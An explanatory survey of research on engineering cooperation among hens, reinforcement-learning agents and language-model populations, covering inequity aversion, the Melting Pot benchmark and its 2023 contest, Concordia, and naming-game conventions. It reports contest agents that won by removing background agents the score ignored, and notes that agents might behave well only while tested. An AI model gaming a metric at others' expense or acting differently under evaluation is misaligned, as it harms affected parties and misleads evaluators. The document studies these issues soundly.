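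Other reports are similarly mixed. Ellen's doctoral thesis, *Genetics of survival in cannibalistic laying hens*, reports no significant effect in the second generation of selection. She suspected environmental factors and still thought the prospects good. Ellen and Bijma's conference presentation, *Breeding programs to improve survival time in laying hens*, reports a smaller gain from selection than expected, and they conclude that the level of mortality strongly affects the response. When few hens die, families hardly differ in survival, so a breeder has little to select on. Muir's line started at 68 percent mortality, so his results are a poor guide to what a healthier flock would gain.

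A trial with pigs also failed, for less obvious reasons. Researchers bred two groups of pigs whose genetic effects on their companions' growth were expected to differ by 14 grams a day. The pigs lived in pens of six unrelated animals, and the two groups grew equally fast. However, the pigs predicted to have the better effect on their companions bit one another's ears less and did less damage to tails. The expected difference in growth may have been too small to detect after one generation. The researchers had also limited harmful behaviour to protect the animals, which may have left less harm for the better genes to prevent.

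Breeding companies have nonetheless adopted the approach. Wageningen University & Research reports in *Breeding against feather pecking* that companies using its models say they are losing fewer birds. The breeding company Lohmann Tierzucht reports more cautiously in *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens* that family selection in group cages reduced feather pecking without eliminating it, and that the move to cage-free housing and the bans on beak treatment then raised the risk again.

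### Larger groups and new companions

Cage-free housing puts hens into much larger groups than cages do. Griffing (1968) showed in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* that when breeders select in groups of one size and measure the result in groups of another, neither individual nor group selection can ensure that average performance does not get worse.

The formula for total breeding value shows why. A hen who lays 10 extra eggs but causes each companion to lay 1 fewer adds 10 − 8 = 2 eggs to the total for a cage of nine, so a breeder would keep her. If her effect on each companion stayed the same in a cage of twelve, she would change the total by 10 − 11 = −1 egg. For most traits, the effect per companion probably shrinks as the group grows, which would make this change smaller. But feather pecking and cannibalism are worse problems in larger groups. As of 2014, Ellen and colleagues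 knew of no experiment that had tried to improve such traits in large groups.

New companions cause a similar problem, because animals often treat strangers differently from those they grew up with, and pig farmers regularly mix their groups. Social effects also seem to carry over poorly from one population to another. In two crosses of laying hens, the genetic effects on a bird's own survival were almost perfectly correlated between the crosses, but the correlation for effects on companions was only 0.41. A breeder could therefore use one cross to predict quite well which families would survive in the other, but much less well how those families would affect their companions.

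Muir could avoid most of these difficulties because he controlled how the hens were housed and bred. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which group selection works best: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and no survivors from failed groups breeding in new ones. These conditions are rare in nature, but a breeder with cages can impose them. Muir could also score a family within a year, the outcome was easy to count, and a failed cage meant losing only hens. Breeding from a few good families causes inbreeding, which later programmes have had to restrict.

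The hen experiment is evidence that selecting by group results can quickly improve social behaviour that nobody specified, in groups like those the breeder tested. But it is not evidence about artificial agents that talk or plan. Unlike hens, such agents could agree on a strategy with each other, or behave well only while they are being tested.

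## Learning agents given envy and guilt

Muir bred for results, but designers can also start with a drive and see what society it produces. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They added simple versions of envy and guilt to the rewards of learning agents, let groups of five learn together in two simulated worlds, and measured how each group fared.

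### Cleanup and Harvest

Both worlds are grids in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. It sees only the 15 by 15 area of squares around itself. It can also fine other agents with a beam, and a successful fine takes 1 point from the agent that fires the beam and 50 from the target.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river, and the river steadily fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each game starts just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, which earns no reward, before anyone can eat. Once a few agents are cleaning, each of the others does best by staying in the field and collecting apples.

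Harvest resembles the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, but with fines instead of temporary removal. At each time step, an empty spot has no chance of growing a new apple if there are no apples nearby, a 0.5 percent chance if there is one, 2 percent if there are two and 5 percent if there are three or more. Agents in Harvest must therefore limit how many apples they pick, rather than do work for the group as they must in Cleanup.

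### The formula for envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. If N agents earn r₁ to r_N, their formula gives agent i the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] × (sum of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) over the other agents j) − [β / (N − 1)] × (sum of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0) over the other agents j)

The first penalty, weighted by α, grows as others get ahead of agent i. The second, weighted by β, grows as agent i gets ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues treat the two as reductionist models of envy and guilt. They tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

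Suppose one agent cleans the river and earns 0 points while the other four earn 4 each. The cleaner is 4 points behind each of the other four, so its envy penalty is (5/4) × 16 = 20 and its utility is −20. Each of the others is 4 points ahead of one agent, so its guilt penalty is (0.05/4) × 4 = 0.05 and its utility is 3.95. The group earns 16 points, but its members' utilities add up to −4.2.

An agent with envy alone can raise its utility slightly by fining another agent, even though both lose points. If the cleaner fines one of the others, its own earnings fall to −1 and the target's fall to −46. The cleaner is now 5 points behind each of the other three agents, so its envy penalty is (5/4) × 15 = 18.75 and its utility rises from −20 to −19.75.

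Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final earnings, but apples arrive one at a time. A comparison of rewards at a single time step would mostly compare zeros. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each r in the two penalties with a running score of recent earnings:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how fast old earnings fade. The agents can see one another's scores, and the penalties apply at every time step.

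Smoothing makes guilt much stronger than one would expect from β = 0.05. In a follow-up paper, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), scores fade by a factor of 0.975 per step. An apple therefore adds 1 to the eater's score on the first step, 0.975 on the next, then about 0.95, and these amounts sum to 1 / (1 − 0.975) = 40. If the eater stays ahead of all four others, guilt over the apple subtracts 0.05 × 40 = 2 points from its reward, or about 1.4 after discounting. The apple itself is worth only 1 point, so an agent in the lead may do best to stop eating.

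### Which drive helped in which world

Agents with neither drive failed to cooperate in either world. The two drives had nearly opposite effects:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

In Cleanup, two of the five agents in each guilty group regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group gathered many apples without punishing anyone. In Harvest, envious agents fined those who picked too much. The others learned to pick more slowly, and the orchard lasted.

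Each fine destroyed 51 points, as much as the group gets from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe the method as grossly inefficient. The society would therefore look much better to a designer who counted only apples and ignored the points lost to fines.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties to test whether timing mattered. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. A learner has trouble connecting a greedy act with an empty field hundreds of steps later, but without the added delay, the penalty for inequality arrives soon after the act. The drives thus helped partly by making the dilemma easier to learn, which has little to do with fairness.

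### Why the formula did not predict the society

Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms with apples and a button, and the agents behaved as the names of their drives suggest. Guilty agents often pressed a button that gave apples to the other agent, even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained none themselves. From these tests alone, one might well expect guilt to help every group and envy to harm it.

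Larger groups behaved differently because each drive's effect depended on how an agent could reduce its penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its lead fastest by cleaning, which grows apples for others. In Harvest, a guilty agent's lead depends on a layout of apples that keeps changing, so guilt does not reliably make it stop picking apples when it should.

Envy changes behavior through how other agents react to fines. In Harvest, an agent that gets ahead is often picking too fast, and a fine discourages that. In Cleanup, a fine may push an agent to try something new, but it does not make cleaning more attractive.

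The drives also differ in how many agents must have them. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a rough model of a large group in which x of the N agents cooperate. In the short run, a selfish agent earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d greater than c. The selfish agent's lead over the group average is (d − c) × x/N, so guilt lowers its utility to

d − β × (d − c) × x/N

This falls below c only if β × x/N is greater than 1. If smoothing brings the effective β to 2, as in the calculation above, more than half of the group must be cooperating before an agent gains by cooperating. The model is too simple to predict the number of cleaners in a group of five, but it explains why others' guilt does little to help a lone cooperator. A single envious agent, by contrast, can start fining others on its own.

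The effects of guilt and envy also depend on what agents learn first, which the definitions of these drives do not specify. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt can work in Cleanup because early learning there produces several cooperators. In Harvest, early learning produces selfish pickers, which gives an envious agent someone to punish.

Guilty agents did badly among selfish ones. Suppose the cleaner in the earlier example is guilty and the other four agents are selfish. The cleaner is behind, so it has no guilt penalty, and the others have no social drive, so nothing in any agent's reward function leads them to share the work. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because groups in Cleanup cooperated only when every agent was guilty. Designers who test guilty agents only with one another will miss this weakness, but tests with unfamiliar partners, such as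 Melting Pot, can expose it.

### Letting the drives evolve

If designers cannot work out which drive suits a world, they can search for one. Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network that turns everyone's recent earnings into an extra reward. They evolved the network's settings in a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or Harvest.

The result depended on the selection criterion, as it did with the hens. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which spread according to that agent's own earnings. With randomly drawn partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a social reward, and only moderately better in Harvest. In another version, all five players shared one reward network, which spread according to the whole group's earnings. These groups did as well as those with hand-written envy and guilt.

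Individual reward networks also worked well when Wang and colleagues matched cooperative agents with one another. Matching agents this way requires reliable information about who cooperates, which designers may not have outside a simulation.

Different rewards evolved in the two worlds. In Cleanup, one of the network's two final weights shrank almost to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple preference for others being rewarded. In Harvest, both weights grew large, with opposite signs, and they suspect that agents needed a more complex reward to keep others from taking too much. If they are right, a reward that evolved in one world could fail in the other, even though agents in both worlds eat apples and carry the same beam.

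### Mixing agents with different concern for others

A population might also do better if its members do not all have the same drive. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a preferred division of rewards, which they express as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with a target of 45° wants to earn as much as the others do on average, and one with a target of 90° wants everything to go to the others. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its target and the actual angle. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each game, in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. These are some of their average results, with equality on a scale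 from 0 to 1:

| Population | Harvest: group reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Rewards were very unequal among the pure altruists. Each agent favoured the others getting the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most came to work for the group, while a few specialised in taking what the rest provided.

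McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In both worlds, the mixed populations had a significantly higher median reward per agent than the uniform ones. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. The best mixed populations had targets that varied around 75°, while the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, so a uniform population at 75° might have done just as well. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations in Harvest, there was some evidence that a wider spread of targets helped when average concern for others was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not significant.

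### Later tests with other groups

Recent work confirms that inequity aversion can help in Cleanup, but its benefit in Harvest looks much less dependable. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with the same kind of reward using a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup, groups of five averaged 964 points, against 248 for agents without a social drive. In Harvest, groups of seven averaged −1,935 points, against 211 without the drive. The inequity-averse agents in Harvest nearly stopped picking or fired at one another.

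The average of −1,935 is very uncertain, with a margin of error of 4,576 points either way, so some groups did far worse than others. The experiment differed from the original in group size, and its agents could also see the whole map, so it tests whether the finding carries over to other conditions and is not an exact repeat.

Mohamed and colleagues chose the strengths of envy and guilt by testing several settings on three random seeds and picking the one with the highest total reward after a deduction for variability. They then trained new groups with that setting on eight fresh seeds, which gave the average of −1,935. The failure is more worrying because this selection did not ensure an acceptable result on new seeds.

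Group size also mattered in Cleanup. Groups of three earned 820 points and groups of seven earned 345, although Mohamed and colleagues had tuned the drives separately for each size. They suspect that larger groups give an agent more chances to fall behind somebody, but they did not isolate the cause.

They also found that strong guilt could stop agents from eating altogether, as the calculation with smoothed scores suggests. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Mohamed and colleagues changed the reward to also count what each agent could expect to earn. In this version, agents estimated one another's rewards instead of seeing them. Groups of five then earned 1,353 points, and their poorest member earned about 252, compared with 96 under the original kind of reward.

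That improvement depended on the agents seeing the whole map. When they could see only a 15-by-15 window, the estimate of future earnings misled them about who was ahead, and cooperation collapsed. Removing the estimate partly restored cooperation. The same change to the reward therefore helped in one test and hurt in another, even though the rules of the game were the same.

Other designs combine concern for others with a dislike of inequality. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) report that agents with both drives earned higher and more equal rewards in Cleanup and Harvest than agents with inequity aversion alone. They think altruism leads agents to contribute and fairness makes the contributions mutual. Like most of the experiments above, theirs gives every agent the same reward for an apple.

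Inequity aversion works poorly when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent version of Harvest in which two agents start nearer the apples. Inequity-averse agents performed poorly there, as did purely selfish ones.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at agents with envy and guilt, using a version of Harvest in which five agents got half a point per apple and five got one and a half points. The low earners fell behind through no fault of the others, received heavy envy penalties and stopped moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples and sustained their harvest, so a sustainability score for them alone would have looked good.

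Demir and colleagues also gave agents in the same world a target of 45° in McKee and colleagues' scheme. Both types fired their beams equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners, because temporarily removing them from play narrowed the earnings gap. The drive was intended to make agents share, but it gave low earners a reason to attack agents that might be cooperating fully.

Demir and colleagues largely removed these problems by scoring each agent's recent earnings against its own best and worst so far, among other changes. A low earner that is doing as well as it can then has no reason to envy a high earner doing the same. But the agents also no longer object when one of them gets three times as much per apple as another. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the intended society is meant to have everyone cooperate or everyone get an equal share.

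## Melting Pot: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Designers usually tested the agents designed to have envy and guilt with the same partners they had trained with. Agents that train together learn one another's habits as well as the game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a game that shows the effect. Eight agents collect tokens in three colours. When two agents meet, they earn more the more closely their colours match. All three colours are worth the same, so a group can settle on any of them.

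With one learning algorithm, the agents averaged 4.4 points among themselves. When one of them joined seven strangers who all favoured the same colour, it averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 points, depending on the colour. Agents that had trained with those strangers earned between 3.2 and 3.7, so the strangers were not especially difficult partners. The newcomer scored lower because it had learned a convention that they did not share.

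Each agent's environment includes the behaviour of the other agents, so a change of partners changes the problem even if the rules stay the same. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, and the proportion may change from day to day.

### How the test works

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues developed at DeepMind, keeps the physical world the same and changes the company. A test has five steps:

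1. Researchers choose a world, which consists of a map, objects and rules.
2. They train the agents they want to test in that world, by any method and for as long as they like. Leibo and colleagues gave each agent a billion time steps, or about a million games of the usual length.
3. The authors of the test separately train a background population, whose members the tested agents never meet in training. They choose a behaviour, reward the background agents for it, and check the result in 10 to 30 games. For complicated behaviour, they join several learned skills with a short script. One background agent in Cleanup, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning.
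4. The researchers put tested and background agents into the world together, and nobody learns any further. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority. In visitor mode, they are the minority.
5. They calculate the average reward of the tested agents, leaving out the background agents.

To compare results across games, Leibo and colleagues rescale this average:

score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

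Here R is the tested agents' average reward, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest averages among all agents in the comparison. The comparison includes agents that move at random and "exploiters", selfish agents that train directly on the test scenario.

The 2021 version had 21 worlds and about 85 test scenarios. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds and more than 250 scenarios. They kept the same training budget but trained each kind of agent three times per world instead of once, which is still too few runs to rule out a rare failure.

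The 2021 version also included a test in which copies of a single agent fill every place. In one world, agents have to keep two chemical cycles running to produce food. One algorithm's agents averaged 237.9 points in training but only 1.5 in this test, because some of them had learned to do one job and rely on others for the rest. The guilty groups in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did much of the cleaning, might have the same weakness, since five copies of an agent that never cleaned would leave the river dirty.

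### Residents with greedy visitors

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which were trained on the whole group's average reward. One of the worlds was a sixteen-agent version of Perolat and colleagues' orchard. In two resident scenarios, the strangers picked too many apples and often fired the beam that removes others from play. The residents' best response was to pick sparingly and fire at strangers who came too close to a patch.

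The table gives the average points per tested agent. The ranges cover three learning algorithms.

| Group | Selfish | Prosocial | Moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar agents | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 tested agents, 2 strangers | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 tested agents, 6 strangers | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 | 2.3 |

The prosocial agents collected three to four times as much as the selfish ones when they played only with each other. Two strangers in a group of sixteen removed most of that advantage, and six reversed it. The selfish agents earned about 16 points whoever they played with, because they showed no restraint that strangers could exploit.

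The bottom row also shows how rescaling can mislead. Two of the selfish populations had the highest average there, 16.7, so both received a perfect score of 1. Yet they earned little more than half of what sixteen agents moving at random would earn among themselves. Agapiou and colleagues warn about a similar problem in a world called Coins, where random agents did so badly that every trained population got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate.

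### A visitor among hare hunters

Another world is based on the stag hunt, a standard game about trust. When two agents meet, each gets 4 points if both have chosen to hunt stag. A stag hunter that meets a hare hunter gets nothing, while a hare hunter always gets 2. In one visitor scenario, a single tested agent joins seven strangers who mostly hunt hare, so it should hunt hare too.

One algorithm's prosocial agents had averaged 41.6 points in training, the best result of any agents in this world. As visitors among the hare hunters, they averaged 2.4, barely more than the 1.3 that an agent moving at random earned. The selfish agents trained with the same algorithm dropped only from 29.5 to 26.4. An exploiter earned 54.4, so the rescaled scores were 0.02 for the prosocial agents and 0.47 for the selfish ones.

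Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only cooperative strategies in training, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when the same agents visited seven stag hunters, where cooperation was the right choice, they averaged 16.4 points against 34.1 for the selfish agents. Another possible cause is the lazy agent problem. An agent that shares the group's reward is rewarded for what others do, so it may not learn to do much itself.

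### Where prosocial training helped

Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones on average in both versions of Melting Pot. The clearest exception was Cleanup, where selfish agents collected nothing in training, whichever algorithm they used, while prosocial agents averaged between 36.9 and 188.6 points. When three strangers who never cleaned joined four prosocial agents, the prosocial agents' average dropped to between 3.5 and 28.4, while selfish agents in the same position still got nothing.

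In the 2022 version, prosocial agents also did best in the stag hunt, reversing the earlier result. The algorithm that came last overall in 2021 came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a new component that keeps rewards on a similar scale during learning. They had not tuned each algorithm carefully and present their results as a rough guide. Neither version is good evidence that selfish training generally produces sturdier societies.

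Some of the prosocial agents' low scores also came from behaviour that a designer might want. In one scenario, a tested agent visits seven strangers who cooperate unconditionally in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 4 points for betraying a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one, and a betrayed cooperator gets nothing. According to the scenario's description, a rational visitor should exploit the strangers. Selfish visitors averaged between 21.3 and 30.9 points, and prosocial ones between 5.5 and 6.0. A designer who wanted considerate agents would have to treat lower scores in this scenario as better.

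In one Cleanup scenario, three tested agents join four altruists who clean the river and rarely eat. The visitors should eat, since the altruists already do the cleaning. Selfish visitors averaged between 91.5 and 330.6 points here, though they had collected nothing when playing only with each other. A designer would need the other Cleanup scenarios to tell whether these visitors had noticed that the river needed no more cleaning or simply never cleaned.

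Leibo and colleagues also measured how much the background agents earned in scenarios where the tested agents were not the majority. On average, background agents earned more with prosocial partners than with selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking worlds, where the prosocial agents had never learned the task properly. Agents with lower scores can therefore be better partners, but the main score doesn't include the background agents' earnings.

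### What the 2023 contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which more than 100 teams designed agents for four of the worlds, including Cleanup. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then scored entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 games per entry. Eight teams beat the best result from the 2022 version.

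The winning agents followed hand-written rules and had learned none of their behaviour. Their designers wrote a separate set of rules for each world and adjusted it after watching the agents perform. The rules included ways to find routes, stay out of the line of fire and tell fellow entrants from strangers.

In a video of a world about claiming territory, two tested agents from one entry remove the only background agent and then divide the land between themselves. This counts as a success because the score does not measure what happens to the background agent. Teams with high scores often left the background agents with low rewards, and the problem was worst with hand-written rules. The top two teams ranked highest because of their results in a few worlds, and they did very badly in others.

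The final scenarios were not completely new to the teams. For ten days beforehand, teams could submit agents to 12 of the 51 scenarios, see their scores and revise the agents. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

They draw three lessons from these problems. They had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, but had not anticipated hand-written agents that would. They would now rank teams on each world separately and make the scenarios more varied. They would also use several measures of welfare, which would have made it harder to win by harming strangers. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed two such measures in 2021, the background agents' average reward and how equally reward is distributed among them, but the contest ranked teams only on the tested agents'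 reward.

A profile of each team's abilities can also reveal more than a single rank. Trivedi and colleagues estimated such profiles for eight teams, and the overall winner ranked worst at the prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond the high score* (2025) extends this approach, using the contest's scores to estimate the abilities that cooperation requires.

### Partners that nobody built

Even with better measures, a Melting Pot score covers only the partners that its designers thought of and managed to build. In one version of the orchard, the rooms have two entrances, so two agents have to trust each other to guard a room and not strip it of apples. Leibo and colleagues wanted trustworthy background agents for this world but did not know how to train agents to trust. Instead, they penalised the background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. These agents then guarded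 one entrance and picked apples only on their own side. They are useful partners for an agent that already understands trust, but they stay on their side because of the penalty.

Leibo and colleagues answer that the collection can grow because anyone can add a scenario, and that better learning algorithms will make it possible to train better background agents. The number of scenarios roughly tripled within two years. But new scenarios can only add partners that people can imagine and train, while released agents will also meet other companies' products and people who want to cheat them. Agapiou and colleagues say that measuring AI's social consequences in the real world will always be desirable, and they do not offer Melting Pot as a substitute.

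Agents can also train in the same Melting Pot game they are tested in. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) instead trains agents on five of the games and tests them on a sixth. After release, agents are likely to face new partners and new situations at the same time. They may also keep learning from their partners, which a Melting Pot test does not allow.

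### Concordia and agents that talk

Several of the contest's organisers then ran a similar competition in 2024 for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on it. In the Concordia simulator, agents describe in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens and provides their observations. The competition's five worlds involved coordinating on which pub to visit, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers and a reality show.

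Teams wrote the code around a language model that they did not train or choose, so richer teams could not win just by using a better model. The code could store memories, do calculations or prepare the model's input text. The organisers tested the agents as residents and as visitors, among strangers with strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

Smith and colleagues made it harder for an agent to raise its score at the strangers' expense. Their method scores an agent by the proportion of all agents present, including the background agents, that cooperate with one another. It uses only scenarios in which an agent does well by finding gains it can share with others, so exploiting an altruist earns no reward. The organisers have to decide in advance what counts as cooperation in each world, which is easier for haggling over a price than for forming a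 state.

The contest also partly addressed the shortage of partners. After ranking the entries in new scenarios, the organisers had the top five play one another to decide the winner. The finalists therefore faced agents that the organisers had not designed.

Some agents were moderately successful at negotiating, but they struggled in complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Residents of the orchard also had to enforce a norm when greedy strangers arrived. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so current ones may not have the same weaknesses.

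Agents that have never met may still share habits if they run on the same language model. Designers who build both the tested and background agents on one model could find that they cooperate easily, but learn little about how the tested agents would get on with agents built on a different model.

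## Populations of language models: naming, giving and fishing

Muir and the designers of guilty agents chose what to reward. A designer who builds agents on a language model starts with a system that already has social habits from training. Three experiments put copies of one such model together and recorded what the group did. The agents had to settle on a name in the first experiment, could give resources to strangers in the second, and fished in a shared lake in the third.

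### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. The instructions described a two-player game without mentioning a group, and the agents earned no reward for agreeing on one letter as a group.

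The agents still agreed on one letter. The experiment covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama model. With each model, several letters were about equally common at first, and then one took over completely. This happened within 15 rounds of play for all but the oldest model, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups that could choose from all 26.

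Agreement spreads because agents mostly repeat a letter that has just matched and drop one that has just failed to match. A letter that by chance becomes slightly more common than the others matches more often, so the agents using it keep it while others switch.

If the agents had no preference among the letters, each letter should win about equally often over many runs. With the whole alphabet available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. Ashery and colleagues then used ten letters without A. On their first move, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference among these ten, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

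### How unbiased agents form a biased group

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with a fair coin. Yet its groups favoured M. The bias developed over the agents' first few encounters:

1. In the first encounter, Q and M are equally likely, so an agent is equally likely to come away with any of four memories: a match on Q, a match on M, or a mismatch in which it chose either letter.
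2. In the second encounter, an agent that has just had a match repeats its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and an agent that has just had a mismatch switches 97.3 percent of the time. Averaged over the four memories, the chance of choosing M is 48.7 percent, which is still not a significant preference.
3. In the third encounter, the agent's reaction to its history depends on which letter is involved. The average chance of choosing M rises to 56.3 percent.
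4. M is now slightly more common, so agents that choose it have more matches. A match makes them very likely to choose M again, and the lead grows until the whole group uses M.

The table shows the third step. Each row gives the chance that the agent chooses a letter next, given its history with that letter.

| First two encounters | If the letter is M | If the letter is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the letter and had a mismatch, then switched and met a partner who chose it | 84.8% | 45.1% |
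| Had a match on the other letter, then met a partner who chose this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Met a partner who chose the letter, then switched to it and had a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Had two matches on the letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Every row favours M, and most of the difference comes from the first row. An agent that has failed with both letters usually returns to M if it started with M, but returns to Q less than half the time if it started with Q. The model is therefore biased in how an agent reacts to failure, so the bias does not show in an agent that has not yet played. Ashery and colleagues think 56.3 percent understates the effect in a real group, where some partners have played longer and already lean further towards M.

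### Larger groups

The size of a group can change which option it tends to prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* without running thousands of language models at once. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. They recorded a model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. The results closely matched those of groups run directly on the models.

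They tested eleven pairs of words with GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. Some groups of 24 agents exaggerated a lone agent's preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference that a lone agent lacked. Lone agents leaned almost the same way between "her" and "his" with all four models, but groups using QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups using GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

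A lone Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed that preference. A tester who tried only groups of four would therefore have predicted the wrong word for a larger group.

As groups grew, they settled on the favoured word more often, until they did so every time. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent to 100 percent. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Larger groups were thus more predictable, as in Macy and Evtushenko's error-prone crowds, but a designer cannot tell from this which word a group will settle on.

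For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term subtracts the agents that leave memory k, and the sum adds those that arrive. Once every agent remembers only the same word, the shares stop changing, so agreement on either word is a resting point. In most cases, agreement was stable either only on the favoured word or on both words, and in the second case the group's starting point determined which one it settled on. For Llama 3.1 with "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable, and large simulated groups often failed to agree.

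### Overturning a name with a committed minority

Ashery and colleagues started with groups whose members remembered only one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter, whatever the others did. The rest of the group adopted the minority's letter if the minority was large enough; otherwise the group stayed mixed.

The number of committed agents needed to make a group switch letters depended heavily on the model and the letter. Where any were needed, the share ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 (16 agents in a group of 24). Groups gave up Q more easily than M, and groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned Q for M without any committed agents.

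In experiments with people, the tipping point has been about 25 percent. An operator who relied on that figure would have badly overestimated how well some of these groups could resist a few hostile agents. For most of the models, Ashery and colleagues looked for the smallest minority that could win within 30 rounds. A smaller minority might win given more rounds, so the higher thresholds are not guarantees either.

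### Giving to strangers

Unlike choosing a letter, being generous requires an agent to give up resources. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether groups could learn to be generous over successive generations. Twelve agents start with 10 units of a resource each. In each of 12 rounds, every agent is paired with a partner it has never met before. One agent in each pair, the donor, may give up any amount, and the other receives twice that amount. If all donors gave everything, agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units. But a donor always has more in the short run if it keeps its units.

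Before playing, each agent writes itself a short strategy. After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write modified strategies for themselves. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

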